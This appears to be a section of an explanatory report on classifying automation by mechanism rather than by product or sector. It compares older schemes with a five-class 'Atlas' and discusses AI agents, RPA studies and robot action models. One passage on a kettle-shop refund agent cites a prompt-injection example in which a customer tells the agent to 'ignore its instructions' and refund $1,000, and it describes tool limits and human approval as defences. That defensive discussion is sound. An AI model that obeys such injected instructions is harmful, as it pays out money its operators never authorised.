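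### Why "software" is not one mechanism

Some statistical evidence suggests that "software" does not mean mostly rule-based workflows, so it may be no safer a label than "robot" or "AI". To study how technologies affect wages and employment, the economist Michael Webb scored occupations by how closely their tasks resemble the text of patents, with separate scores for software, robots and AI. Garg and colleagues compared Webb's software score with the American labels in the Atlas across 762 occupations.

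Occupations with high software scores, meaning those that resemble software patents, tended to have a slightly smaller share of tasks in the rule-based workflow class (correlation −0.14) and a larger share in physical execution, the class for machines that move things (0.37). If "software" meant rule-based workflow, the first correlation should have been positive.

Garg and colleagues explain this by noting that many software patents describe programs that control industrial equipment. Suppose an inventor patents a program that opens a valve when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. The patent covers software, but its text is about valves, pressure and boilers, so it resembles a boiler operator's tasks more than a payroll clerk's. In the Atlas, the operator's task of opening the valve would probably come under physical execution.

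Both correlations are modest. Squaring them gives the share of variation the measures have in common, about 14% for physical execution and 2% for rule-based workflow. They are also not independent evidence, because each task has only one class. An occupation with many physical execution tasks has fewer left for workflows, so a positive correlation with one class tends to lower the correlation with the other. Webb's robot score, by comparison, correlates at 0.72 with physical execution, so a narrower product label can match a mechanism quite well.

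The result may also have a second cause. A firm that writes its own rules for payroll or claims has little reason to patent them, so patents may under-represent the most ordinary office software. Someone would have to sort the patents themselves by mechanism to distinguish this explanation from the one Garg and colleagues give.

### Every sector can use every mechanism

A sector describes what an organisation supplies, such as medical care or food. Supplying almost anything involves moving objects, following procedures, handling documents, making plans and judging uncertain facts. The table gives an example of each mechanism in each of three sectors.

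| Mechanism | Hospital | Retailer | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical execution | A robot disinfects rooms with ultraviolet light | A machine scrubs the shop floor | A robot milks the cows |
| Rule-based workflow | Software compares invoices with orders | Software runs the payroll | Software reorders feed when stock falls below two tonnes |
| Information transformation | A program transcribes a consultation | A program translates a kettle's manual | A program summarises a vet's reports |
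| Planning and control | Software builds the nurses' roster | Software assigns deliveries to drivers | Software chooses when to water each field |
| Inference or scoring | A model flags a suspicious X-ray | A model forecasts next month's sales | A model detects diseased leaves in photographs |

Each column shows all five mechanisms in one sector, and each row shows one mechanism in three sectors. "Automation in healthcare" could refer to any of the five hospital examples, which need different equipment and leave different work for people. A hospital manager with a new invoice system can learn more from a retailer with the same kind of system than from a hospital with a disinfecting robot.

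The same use of service robots can be common in several sectors. Eurostat found that among firms with service robots in 2018, 65% in retail, 64% in wholesale trade and 71% in the manufacture of food, drink and tobacco used them for warehouse management. Sostero calls such work "manufacturing-adjacent" because it is essentially the same whether the warehouse belongs to a shop or a factory.

The mix of mechanisms also varies between countries, even though the Atlas uses the same list of tasks for all of them. Rule-based workflow accounts for more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones, while physical execution rises from roughly 5% to 25%. Banks in Malawi and Norway belong to the same sector, but the same mechanisms may not be practical in both.

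Outsourcing causes a further problem. If the kettle shop pays an accounting firm to process its invoices, sector statistics will show less clerical work in retail and more in business services, even if the firm uses the same software under the same rules.

### What product and sector data do better

Classifying by product has practical advantages. A firm usually knows what it bought, even if it couldn't say whether the purchase performs planning or scoring. Products also have prices, which a mechanism such as "physical execution" lacks. In 2018, about 5,000 medical robots sold for roughly $2.8 billion, an average of $560,000 each. Households bought 16.3 million robots that year, such as vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, for about $3.66 billion, or around $225 each. An investor or a hospital planning its budget needs these figures.

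Economists can use customs records to track some products across borders. At the time of Sostero's review, the main international system of customs codes and the EU's own version both had a heading for industrial robots, 8479.50. Economists could use it to estimate a country's imports of industrial robots without surveying firms. Neither system had a separate code for service robots, and the United Nations' trade classification had no category for robots.

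The strongest argument for the older data may be that it covers earlier years. The IFR has a dataset on industrial robots by country, application and industry. Researchers have used robot counts to study American labour markets from the 1990s, and German ones from 1994 to 2014. Employment and wage statistics by sector go back further. The Atlas describes what was feasible around 2026, so an economist studying what happened to welders in 1998 has to begin with data on robots and car factories.

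For some questions, the product matters more than its mechanism. A regulator recalling a dangerous machine needs to know its make and model. A trade union negotiating over warehouse robots needs to know which warehouses have them and what pace the robots set. Sostero notes that robots that bring shelves to human pickers save the pickers a lot of walking, but can also force them to work at the robots' speed.

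### Building a crosswalk

An economist can use both kinds of data by linking them with a crosswalk, a table that converts one classification into another. Statisticians routinely use crosswalks to compare, for example, American and international lists of occupations. A crosswalk from products to mechanisms would record how much of each product's work each mechanism does.

Counting units would not be enough, because a software licence and a robot arm are not comparable amounts of automation. Hours of human work would be a better measure. Let *h*ₚ be the weekly hours that product *p* takes over, and let *w*ₚₘ be the share of those hours that belongs to mechanism *m*. The total for the mechanism is then

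*H*ₘ = Σₚ *h*ₚ × *w*ₚₘ

Suppose a survey of one region finds the following, with no product used for planning:

| Product | Hours taken over | Physical execution | Rule-based workflow | Information transformation | Inference or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 6,000 | 100% | – | – | – |
| Software robots | 3,000 | – | 90% | – | 10% |
| Language-model assistants | 4,000 | – | 30% | 50% | 20% |

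Rule-based workflow accounts for 3,900 of the 13,000 hours (30%), which is 90% of 3,000 hours plus 30% of 4,000. Physical execution accounts for 6,000 hours (46%), information transformation for 2,000 (15%), and inference or scoring for 1,100 (8%).

A crosswalk from products to mechanisms works best for products with one purpose. A milking robot only milks cows, so its row would hardly change from year to year. Sostero's review contains something like a first draft of such a crosswalk. It lists products such as guided vehicles, kiosks, chatbots and exoskeletons, and records whether each is physical, mobile and autonomous, and whether it deals with workers or customers. These attributes identify most cases of physical execution, but they don't separate the four mechanisms that deliver information.

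General-purpose products are much harder to classify. If firms in the region started using their language-model assistants mainly to fill in forms, the workflow share might rise from 30% to 60% and the information transformation share fall from 50% to 20%. Rule-based workflow would then account for 5,100 hours (39%) and information transformation for 800 (6%), although nobody had bought or cancelled anything. The economist would have to measure the shares again every year or two, which removes much of the convenience of using sales data.

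Products that work together cause a different error. A bank may approve loans with a scoring engine from one company and a workflow system from another. A crosswalk by product would put some of the hours under scoring, but in the Atlas the whole approval would go under rule-based workflow, because the score is only an input to it. Fixed shares cannot correct this, because another bank may buy the same scoring engine for analysts who want the score itself.

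Some automation never appears as a product sale. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, and Sostero observes that the business now seems to make robots only for Amazon. Many other suppliers sell a bundle of machines, software, installation and advice that they tailor to each customer, so one "unit" may be a single vehicle or an entire warehouse. The survey would also greatly overestimate the hours of work taken over by a product like Presto Voice unless it covered the agents abroad.

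Connecting sectors with mechanisms takes a similar effort. O\*NET links tasks to occupations but not to industries, so Garg and colleagues built their own links. They compared task and industry descriptions by computer and found 18,968 possible pairs. A language model then removed pairs that shared only vocabulary and not a real production activity, leaving 12,294. They lacked reliable data on industry size, so they gave every detailed industry equal weight within its broader group. The result can show which mechanisms are feasible in an industry's typical tasks, but not how many hours of its work each could take over.

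Better survey questions would make much of this conversion unnecessary. The World Bank's Firm Adoption of Technology survey records which methods a firm uses for common business functions, from manual processes and standard software to specialised systems and advanced equipment. Eurostat could also ask a firm what its most-used system delivers (a moved object, a completed procedure, a text, a plan or an assessment) and who handles the cases that the system can't. Firms could probably answer the first question without understanding mechanisms. The second is harder, because a restaurant with Presto Voice might not have known about the agents in the Philippines.

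## How do other classifications by function compare?

Engineers, economists and patent offices sorted machines and work by function long before the Atlas. Some schemes classify machines, while others classify steps in production, tasks, inventions or uses of AI. A scheme designed for one of these often gives odd results when applied to another.

### Bright's 17 levels of mechanisation

James Bright's 1958 scale classifies production machines by how much they do without a person. Ulrich (1968), in *Stufung und Messung der Mechanisierung und Automatisierung*, a German review of such scales, lists all 17 levels with Bright's examples. They fall into six groups:

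| Levels | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing; a person works by hand or with a hand tool | Tightening a nut with a spanner |
| 3–4 | Supplies the power while a person guides it | A hand drill, a simple lathe |
| 5–8 | Runs through a fixed or programmed cycle, or obeys remote controls | A washing machine |
| 9–11 | Measures something, then signals or records the result | Instruments in a refinery's control room |
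| 12–14 | Uses a measurement to redirect an item, reject it or choose the next operation | A bottling line that removes underfilled bottles |
| 15–17 | Corrects its own work afterwards, during the work or in advance | A grinder that measures one part and adjusts itself for the next |

Bright found no machine that fully met level 16, which requires a machine to correct its performance as it works. The closest was equipment that held a speed or voltage within narrow limits.

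The scale ranks machines in a single order, but different properties separate its levels. The source of power changes between levels 2 and 3, and control passes from the person to the machine between levels 4 and 5. Level 7 depends on where the operator is, because it covers machines that someone operates remotely. It ranks above the programmed machines of level 6, even though a washing machine needs less attention than a remotely operated crane.

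Coombs, in *Die Verbreitung von Mechanisierungstechniken und Theorien der langen Wellen*, objects that the scale combines different aspects of production and so hides how unevenly mechanisation can develop. Frohm and Lindström, in *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing*, later proposed separate seven-step scales for physical and cognitive work.

Bright's levels do separate detecting a problem from acting on it, a distinction that matters in the Atlas. A machine that measures bottles and signals the underfilled ones is at level 10, and one that also removes them is at level 13. The Atlas would probably put the first under inference or scoring and the second under physical execution. But the levels can't separate kinds of office software. A payroll program and a translation program both follow stored instructions and handle no material, so both would be around level 6.

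### Transformation, transfer and control

In *Changing technology and manpower requirements in the engineering industry* (1972), Bell divided production into three functions. Transformation changes the workpiece, transfer moves it to the next place of work, and control directs the other two. Each function has its own degree of mechanisation, so a machine can be high on control and low on transfer, as Coombs points out.

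Suppose a computer-controlled press shapes the body of a kettle in 2 minutes. A worker then takes 6 minutes to collect it and wheel it to the welding bench. A press twice as fast would cut the total from 8 minutes to 7, while a conveyor that halved the transfer time would cut it to 5. A single score for the press would not show that transfer is the bottleneck.

Coombs uses the three functions to describe the history of production. Steam power mechanised transformation in the nineteenth century, but faster machines made slow transport between them a greater drawback. In some German workshops, moving a workpiece could take longer than machining it. Assembly lines and continuous-flow production then mechanised transfer, and after the Second World War engineers turned increasingly to control. In *Mechanisation and the Labour Process from 1850*, Blackburn, Coombs and Green (1985) developed their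 own scheme from the work of Bright and Bell.

The Atlas is less detailed than this classification on physical work, since it puts both the press and the conveyor under physical execution, but more detailed on information. In Bell's scheme, a fixed timer, a program that plans the day's production and a detector that warns of defects could all count as mechanised control, although they produce different outputs.

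The word "control" also has different meanings in these schemes. In Bright's, it refers to whether a person or a machine guides the work, and in Bell's, it is a function of every production process. Both meanings differ from that of "planning and control" in the Atlas.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

Economists more often use the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). A task is routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. The paper also separates manual tasks from those that involve information.

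| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning buildings, driving a truck |
| Information | Calculations by bookkeepers and cashiers | Solving new problems, persuading people |

A non-routine task can be easy for a person. Most adults can read a scrawled cheque or drive through city traffic, but in 2003 nobody could state the rules for either task well enough to program them. Autor and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

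They expected computers to replace workers in routine tasks and to make workers more productive in non-routine information tasks. In non-routine manual tasks, they expected little of either. Their model covers the first two effects:

*Q* = (*L*ᵣ + *C*)^(1 − β) × *L*ₙ^β

Here *Q* is output, *L*ᵣ is labour in routine tasks, *L*ₙ is labour in non-routine tasks and *C* is computer capital. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to non-routine work. Because the model adds *L*ᵣ and *C* together, 60 units of routine labour and 40 of computer capital produce as much as 30 units of routine labour and 70 of computer capital. As computers get cheaper, firms use more of them for routine work, which makes each hour of non-routine work more productive.

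The equation represents all technology by the single quantity *C*, so this scheme sorts tasks rather than technologies. A payroll program and a computer-controlled welding machine differ only in how much they add to *C*. Whether a task is routine depends on what people know about doing it, so matching the kettle invoice is routine whether the shop uses fixed rules, a neural network or a clerk.

For the same reason, the scheme can't separate rule-based workflow from planning and control. The program that assigned deliveries to Ana, Ben and Carl follows explicit instructions for comparing plans, so the task seems to count as routine, as payroll does.

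Learned models cause a bigger problem, since they make "routine" a poor guide to what machines can now do. Autor and colleagues noted that neural networks had so far played little part in the computer revolution. A network can now read a handwritten cheque, although nobody has written down the rules for recognising each letter. The task is arguably still non-routine under the 2003 definition, even though a machine does it.

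Picking has the opposite problem, because it is listed among the routine manual tasks, but Sostero wrote in 2020 that warehouse robots could not reliably pick the wide range of goods sold online. Autor and colleagues help reconcile the two by noting that a well-controlled environment can make up for a machine's lack of flexibility. Picking identical parts from a fixed tray is routine in their sense, but picking any one of thousands of products from a crowded bin probably isn't.

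They can't make that distinction with their data. They measured routine manual work by finger dexterity, using the ratings for each job in an American dictionary of occupations. Their examples, from a US Labor Department handbook, include packing eggs and attaching the hands to watches. Dexterity matters in both, but a dexterity rating doesn't show whether anybody could write the rules for a machine to do the work.

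### How patent offices classify by function

A patent office classifies inventions so that examiners can find similar earlier inventions. According to USPTO's *Examiner's Handbook Chapter One*, the American classification of 1872 separated cooling devices by what they cooled, such as beer or milk. An examiner reviewing a new milk cooler could therefore miss an identical beer cooler and grant a second patent for the same idea.

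To avoid this, the office classified inventions mainly by "proximate function", meaning an invention's direct or necessary function. Patent Librarian's *Searching the USPC* (2008) quotes the office's test, which groups processes or structures that achieve similar results by applying "similar laws of nature to similar substances". The beer and milk coolers meet this test, so they belong together. The other three bases in the American system were industry or use, effect or product, and structure.

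This principle resembles the Atlas's rule against classifying by sector, but it produces much finer classes. A cooler, a welding machine and a conveyor have different proximate functions, while the Atlas would call all three physical execution. The office didn't apply the principle everywhere. It kept some old classes based on industry, such as bee culture and butchering, and later added one for data processing in finance and business. A program that scores card payments for fraud would probably belong in that class, separate from a program that uses the same statistical method to score kettles for leaks. The office has since replaced this system for most patents with one it shares with the European Patent Office.

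The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, classified AI patents along three separate axes in its 2019 report: AI techniques, such as machine learning; functional applications, such as computer vision, robotics, predictive analytics, and planning and scheduling; and fields of use, such as transport or banking. A neural network that finds tumours in X-rays would fall under machine learning, computer vision and medicine.

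The functional axis is the closest to the five mechanisms, but it mixes outputs with inputs. Planning and scheduling describes what a system delivers, while computer vision describes the data it works on. A robot with a camera can count under both robotics and computer vision, but the camera usually wouldn't affect its classification in the Atlas.

The US patent office's AI Patent Dataset sorts AI patents into eight overlapping categories. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force*, by Sytsma and Sousa, lists them as computer vision, evolutionary computation, AI hardware, knowledge processing, machine learning, natural language processing, planning and control, and speech recognition. Some of these are techniques, some are kinds of data and one is equipment. Evolutionary computation, for instance, is a technique that solves problems by imitating natural selection. A patent that used it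 to route delivery vans could count under both evolutionary computation and planning and control.

The dataset's "planning and control" covers methods "to determine and execute plans to achieve goals". The Atlas's class of the same name also includes ordinary optimisation, not just AI, but it excludes software that only executes a plan somebody else has made, which would be a rule-based workflow.

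The two measures aren't interchangeable. Sytsma and Sousa compared patents with O\*NET tasks and found that the occupations most exposed to planning and control patents are generally in business and finance, whereas the Atlas's typical examples are dispatch, routing and scheduling. Part of the difference may come from Sytsma and Sousa's method, which compares the wording of patent titles and task descriptions. A task that involves slings and hooks matches patents that mention them, whether or not the inventions would do the task.

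### Human activities and service technologies

In its 2024 *AI Use Taxonomy*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies what an AI system contributes to a person's goal, regardless of technique or industry. It has 16 activities, and one system can contribute to several. Most of them can be compared with the five mechanisms:

| Nearest mechanism | NIST activities |
|---|---|
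| Physical execution | Robotic automation, vehicular automation |
| Rule-based workflow | Process automation |
| Information transformation | Content creation, content synthesis |
| Planning and control | None by name |
| Inference or scoring | Detection, prediction, image analysis, monitoring |
| No single mechanism | Decision making, recommendation, digital assistance, discovery, information retrieval, performance improvement, personalisation |

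A learned program that builds the nurses' roster would probably count as recommendation if a manager chooses whether to use the roster, and as decision making if the roster takes effect without a manager's approval. The NIST activities therefore capture something close to the stage of control, which the Atlas omits. But they have no separate activity for planning, and they leave out every system without AI.

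The Joint Research Centre's taxonomy, which Sostero calls tentative, classifies technologies by the attributes already described, such as mobility and autonomy. It also classifies them by whether they operate in the service sector and whether businesses or private consumers use them.

The attributes can distinguish machines that do similar work. A fast-food kiosk and a customer-service chatbot may both take orders, but the kiosk is physical and the chatbot is software. The kiosk also shifts part of the cashier's work to the customer, who enters the order. The Atlas's five classes don't record that shift, since a cashier or a customer could use the same mechanism.

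Sostero also proposes recording how far a technology replaces workers or assists them, but the example table has no column for this. Such a column would be hard to fill in because the same technology can do both. For example, a pipe inspection robot assists workers if it reaches places they could never reach, but replaces them if it does an inspection they used to do.

The attributes are of little use for software, because a bank's back-office programs for payroll, translation, rostering and fraud detection could all get the same entries.

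### Two systems in every scheme

Suppose a warehouse robot uses a camera and a neural network to find ordered goods in mixed bins, then lifts them into boxes. At a bank, another neural network estimates the probability that each card payment is fraudulent and sends the estimate to an investigator. Garg and colleagues give warehouse picking as an example of physical execution and risk scoring as an example of inference or scoring. The other placements below are based on applying each scheme's definitions to the two systems.

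| Scheme | Picking robot | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Bright's 17 levels | About 14, since it identifies an item and selects an operation | Poor fit; the nearest is 10, signalling a measurement |
| Transformation, transfer and control | Transfer and control, both mechanised | Poor fit, because there is no workpiece |
| Routine and non-routine tasks | Manual; non-routine if the goods vary widely | Information; non-routine if nobody can state the rules |
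| Proximate function | Handling articles | Assessing risk, but probably in the class for financial data processing |
| WIPO's three axes | Machine learning; robotics and computer vision; industry | Machine learning; predictive analytics; banking |
| US AI patent categories | Machine learning, computer vision, planning and control | Machine learning |
| NIST activities | Robotic automation, image analysis | Detection, prediction |
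| Joint Research Centre attributes | Professional, physical, mobile, autonomous | Professional, software |
| The five mechanisms | Physical execution | Inference or scoring |

Every scheme that can describe both systems puts them in different categories. This agreement is weak evidence that the schemes measure the same thing, because a system that moves goods is easy to distinguish from one that produces a number.

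Two office programs that don't use AI are a harder test. One calculates wages under fixed pay rules, and the other builds a staff roster by ordinary optimisation, choosing the cheapest roster that covers every shift. On Bright's scale, both run stored programs. Both tasks are routine under Autor and colleagues' definition, since each program follows explicit instructions. The WIPO, AI Patent Dataset and NIST schemes exclude both because neither uses AI, and the Joint Research Centre's attributes make them look alike. A patent examiner could separate them by what they compute, but would have no reason to group the roster program with one that sets a furnace's temperature.

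The Atlas classifies the payroll program as a rule-based workflow, and the roster program and furnace controller as planning and control. It is the only one of these schemes that sorts conventional software, as well as AI, by whether it executes a procedure or selects one. It also classifies a letter written from a template and a fixed fraud scorecard separately from payroll, although none of the three needs a learned model.

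NIST's activities and WIPO's functional applications make some of the same distinctions within AI, so the five classes are less original there. For AI, the Atlas adds a single main class for each task, which allows the shares to add up to 100%. For physical work, it is a poor substitute for the older schemes. It gives the press and the conveyor in the kettle factory the same label, so an engineer looking for the bottleneck would still need to separate transformation from transfer.

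## Where do AI agents and learning robots fit?

Most of the systems described so far have an identifiable component that produces the output, such as a rule, a planner or a scoring model. That component is harder to identify when one learned model reads a request, decides what to do and does it. Companies call such systems AI agents when they work on a computer, and robot makers now use similar models to move their robots' arms and legs.

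### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the path, though a language model may carry out some of the steps. In an agent, the model chooses the steps as it goes. It picks a tool (a function such as "look up an order"), reads the result and picks the next tool, repeating this until it finishes, needs human input or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

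OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) makes much the same distinction. It excludes simple chatbots and programs that label messages as angry or calm, because the language model in them does not control what happens next.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that "agent" still has no standard definition and that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different properties. OpenAI's short definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasises the model directing its own process. Taken alone, OpenAI's short definition would also cover a payroll program. Product names don't help much either, since developers use OpenAI's *Agent Builder* to build workflows from nodes.

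Anthropic's distinction resembles the Atlas's boundary between executing a procedure and selecting one, but Anthropic's "workflow" is broader than the Atlas's "rule-based workflow". For example, Anthropic calls a program that writes marketing copy and then translates it a workflow, because code sets the two steps in advance. The Atlas would put the same program under information transformation, because the text is the output.

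Not every agent belongs under planning and control. An agent that translates a manual may plan to look up the technical terms first, but the publisher receives only the translation.

In the "orchestrator-workers" pattern, one model splits a job into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand and hands them to other models. Anthropic counts this as a workflow, but it is a borderline case because a model chooses much of what happens.

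### One refund, handled three ways

Suppose a customer of the kettle shop wants a refund for a leaking $25 kettle. The shop gives full refunds within 30 days if a kettle is faulty or unopened.

With a script, the customer types the order number into a web form and picks a reason from a list. The script looks up the date of sale, applies the rule, and pays or refuses. If the customer picks "other", the request goes to a clerk.

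A script can call a language model when the customer sends an email instead. The model extracts the order number and matches the complaint to one of the reasons on the list. The same code then applies the same rule.

In an agent, the model receives the email, the refund policy in plain English, and tools for searching orders, writing to customers, issuing refunds and passing cases to a clerk. This email has no order number, so the agent searches by name and finds that the customer bought two kettles. It asks the customer which one leaks, requests a photograph and issues the refund. Another case might take fewer steps or more.

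| | Script | Script with a language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the steps | The programmer | The programmer | The model, case by case |
| Class | Rule-based workflow | Rule-based workflow | Depends on what the policy leaves open |
| Is AI material? | No | Yes, if customers only send free text | Yes, if fixed steps could not handle the emails |
| A case outside the policy | Goes to a clerk | Goes to a clerk, unless the model mislabels it | The agent may settle it |

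Both scripts are easy to classify, since the text that the second one extracts only feeds a workflow.

The agent is harder to place because Garg and colleagues' instructions contain no rule for agents. The shop wants a correctly completed refund, which suggests rule-based workflow. But that class requires deterministic execution, and the agent may handle the same email differently from one day to the next. The boundary rule suggests planning and control instead, because the agent selects its own procedure.

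One workable way to classify the agent is by what the policy leaves open. If the policy fixes the result for every case, the agent chooses only the steps for reaching it, and anyone with the policy and the facts can check the result. The closest class is then rule-based workflow. Suppose instead that the shop tells the agent to keep customers satisfied for at most $500 a week and lets it choose between a refund, a replacement and a voucher. The agent is then allocating money under an objective and a constraint, so the task belongs under planning and control.

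The field for AI functions also fits agents badly, because its closest value is "recommendation and decision support", but this agent carries out its own decisions.

The agent brings a new risk even where the class stays the same. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a customer tells the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. If the script's language model received that message, it could at worst label the kettle as faulty, and the code would still pay no more than $25. An agent whose refund tool had no limit could pay the $1,000. The shop can prevent this by writing the limit into the tool, so that a fixed rule again controls that part of the decision. OpenAI also advises having a person authorise large refunds.

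### Scripts and agents on the same office work

*ProAgent* (2023) was an early proposal to add language models to robotic process automation, under the name "agentic process automation". Researchers have since directly compared agentic process automation with robotic process automation.

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) used three practice tasks to test UiPath, a widely used RPA product, and an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent worked from screenshots and controlled the mouse and keyboard.

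| Task | Successful runs: RPA | Agent | Average time: RPA | Agent | Set-up: RPA | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a spreadsheet into a web form whose layout keeps changing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s | – | 40 min | – |
| Watch a share price and report when it falls below $70 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s | 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Copy details from four invoices into a file | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

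The agent failed on the web form because its software froze, but until then it had found the right fields even when they moved. With only ten runs each, the difference in reliability on the invoices was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.087). The set-up times come from building each automation once. The four hours for the invoice robot include about an hour reading documentation and another hour correcting a formatting mistake.

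The invoice agent took 225 minutes less to set up than the script, but redoing its failed runs would gradually use up that time. If a person needs five minutes to notice and redo a failed run, four failures in ten would add an average of two minutes per run. The agent's advantage would then be gone after about 113 runs, or about 53 if the developer's two extra hours are left out. An office that processes invoices every day would soon be better off with the script, while one with a single batch to clear might prefer the agent.

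The researchers first gave the agent short, general instructions, but it froze so often that they switched to complete, numbered ones. For the share price, the steps were to open the browser, go to the page, click the menu, choose the company and report the price. People had fixed the procedure beforehand, so the model mainly had to work out where to click. By the Atlas's boundary, the agent was executing a procedure more than selecting one.

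*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) tested a script and an agent on real work from a Brazilian breast specialist. Each logged in to a laboratory's website, looked up 69 patients and downloaded their mammography and ultrasound reports, then did the same a week later.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports collected | 142 of 142 | 137 of 142 |
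| Wrong or duplicate files collected | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second. Schulz and colleagues leave the reason to future work. They also state that both systems downloaded every expected report for all 65 patients registered with the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the five misses.

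Neither study is a good guide to the success rates of the best agents in late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and the clinic's agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model. The laboratory's website also kept the same layout throughout, so the test didn't measure the adaptability that is supposed to justify the agent's cost. The difference in speed may last longer, because an agent has to run its model between actions and a script doesn't.

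The Atlas would put both of the clinic's systems under rule-based workflow, since fixed criteria determine which reports the doctor wants. It would also record AI as immaterial to the task, because a conventional script can do it. The two systems would therefore get the same labels, even though one takes 13 times as long and costs six times as much.

### Robots that run on one learned model

Traditional robot software uses separate parts to find an object, plan a path and drive the motors. A vision-language-action model does all of this with one network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. World action models, the large and slow controllers mentioned earlier, also predict what will happen next.

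Runway's *Praxis-1* is a current example, which uses what a model learned from video to control real robots. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), the model has 27 billion parameters, predicts video and actions jointly, and became available for anyone to download in November 2026. The launch partners make a legged humanoid for heavy loads, a six-axis industrial arm and a two-armed packing station for warehouses.

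A model of this kind has to turn what it has learned into motor commands. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes how another company trained a model for tabletop robots on 15,060 hours of recorded movement from 12 types of robot body. In the first stage, the model learned to output movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. For example, if a joint can turn 180 degrees and the model has 256 tokens for its position, each token covers about 0.7 degrees, which is precise enough to lift a cup but perhaps not to insert a plug.

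The next stage used flow matching to give the model continuous control. The model learns which way to shift a random value to reach a suitable movement. For example, if the random value is −4 degrees and the suitable movement is 12 degrees, four steps of 4 degrees take the value to 0, 4, 8 and 12. A real model does this for all the joints together and estimates the direction again at each step. In the last stage, people corrected the model's mistakes on real robots, and the model learned from both the movements they replaced and the corrections.

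Suppose a packing robot runs Praxis-1. It recognises a kettle, predicts what will happen if it grips the handle, and moves its arms. These jobs resemble inference, planning and physical execution, but the warehouse is paying for packed boxes. The Atlas's rule for learned control therefore keeps the task in physical execution, with adaptive control as the AI function. The predicted video is only an intermediate result. If an advertising agency used a model with the same video training to make a commercial, the video would be the output and the task would be information transformation.

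AI is probably material to packing mixed goods, but it would not be for an arm that welds the same seam all day.

Patent data support recording separately which robots use AI. Guidetti and colleagues tested whether patenting in core AI (basic techniques such as machine learning) was cointegrated with patenting in traditional robots and in robots with built-in AI. Two series are cointegrated if each drifts over time but they keep a stable long-run relationship. Core AI and AI-enhanced robots had a strong long-run link in China and a weaker one in the United States. These results depended on separating the two kinds of robot, which the Atlas does only through its AI fields. The patent data end in 2019, before any of the models described here existed.

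### Do general-purpose models make the classes obsolete?

The five classes arguably belong to a period when each machine did one job. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many established office automation platforms now include blocks that call agents to draft customer replies, summarise messages or route them to staff. According to Le Fil Robotique's *DeepCybo PhysBrain 1.5 obtient un score de 72,5 sur 28 benchmarks* (2026), one 8-billion-parameter robot model understands scenes, generates actions and predicts future states. If the same network produces every kind of output in much the same way, sorting by mechanism would seem to leave only one class.

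This objection has some merit, because the predictions that made the classes useful are less reliable for agents. Unlike the invoice software, the refund agent reads untidy emails, needs only a paragraph of policy, and may settle an unusual case without stopping. It can also get an order number wrong while writing a fluent reply, an error that used to be typical of information transformation.

The opposite argument is that sorting by output matters more when one product does everything. An economist who hears that a shop bought an agent learns almost nothing about which work has changed. The outputs also still need different checks, whichever model produces them. Garg and colleagues in effect take this side, since they treat AI as a "secondary layer".

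A single product can also combine mechanisms. In the clinic's agent, the language model navigated the website, but Schulz and colleagues used fixed code for the filtering, the downloading and the search for duplicates to reduce ambiguity and the number of tokens the model used. As long as developers have such reasons to divide the work, the difference between executing a procedure and selecting one will exist within agents as well as between products.

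Sorting by output therefore seems the better choice, but for agents the class mainly shows how to check the result and gives much less information about what the system needs or when it will stop. An extra field recording whether people or a model chose the steps would restore some of that information. It would separate the refund script from the refund agent, and the clinic's script from its agent, without adding a sixth class.

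### Grading agents by autonomy

Other schemes ignore the output and grade agents by how much they do without a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles the request and asks the agent to summarise the customer's orders |
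| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the steps, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the request but asks the clerk for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent settles the request, but the clerk must approve refunds over $100 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles everything, and the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to rate the risk of agents they build themselves, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. It places them in a tradition that began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

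Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. For the same reason, autonomy cannot replace the distinction between workflows and agents. The refund script that calls a language model may run with nobody watching. An agent that needs approval for large refunds is only at level 4, but it chooses far more of its own steps than the script does.

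However, autonomy and mechanism are somewhat related. At level 1, the machine delivers a summary for the clerk to read, which is information transformation, but at level 4 it delivers a settled refund. Giving the agent more autonomy may therefore also move the task into another class.

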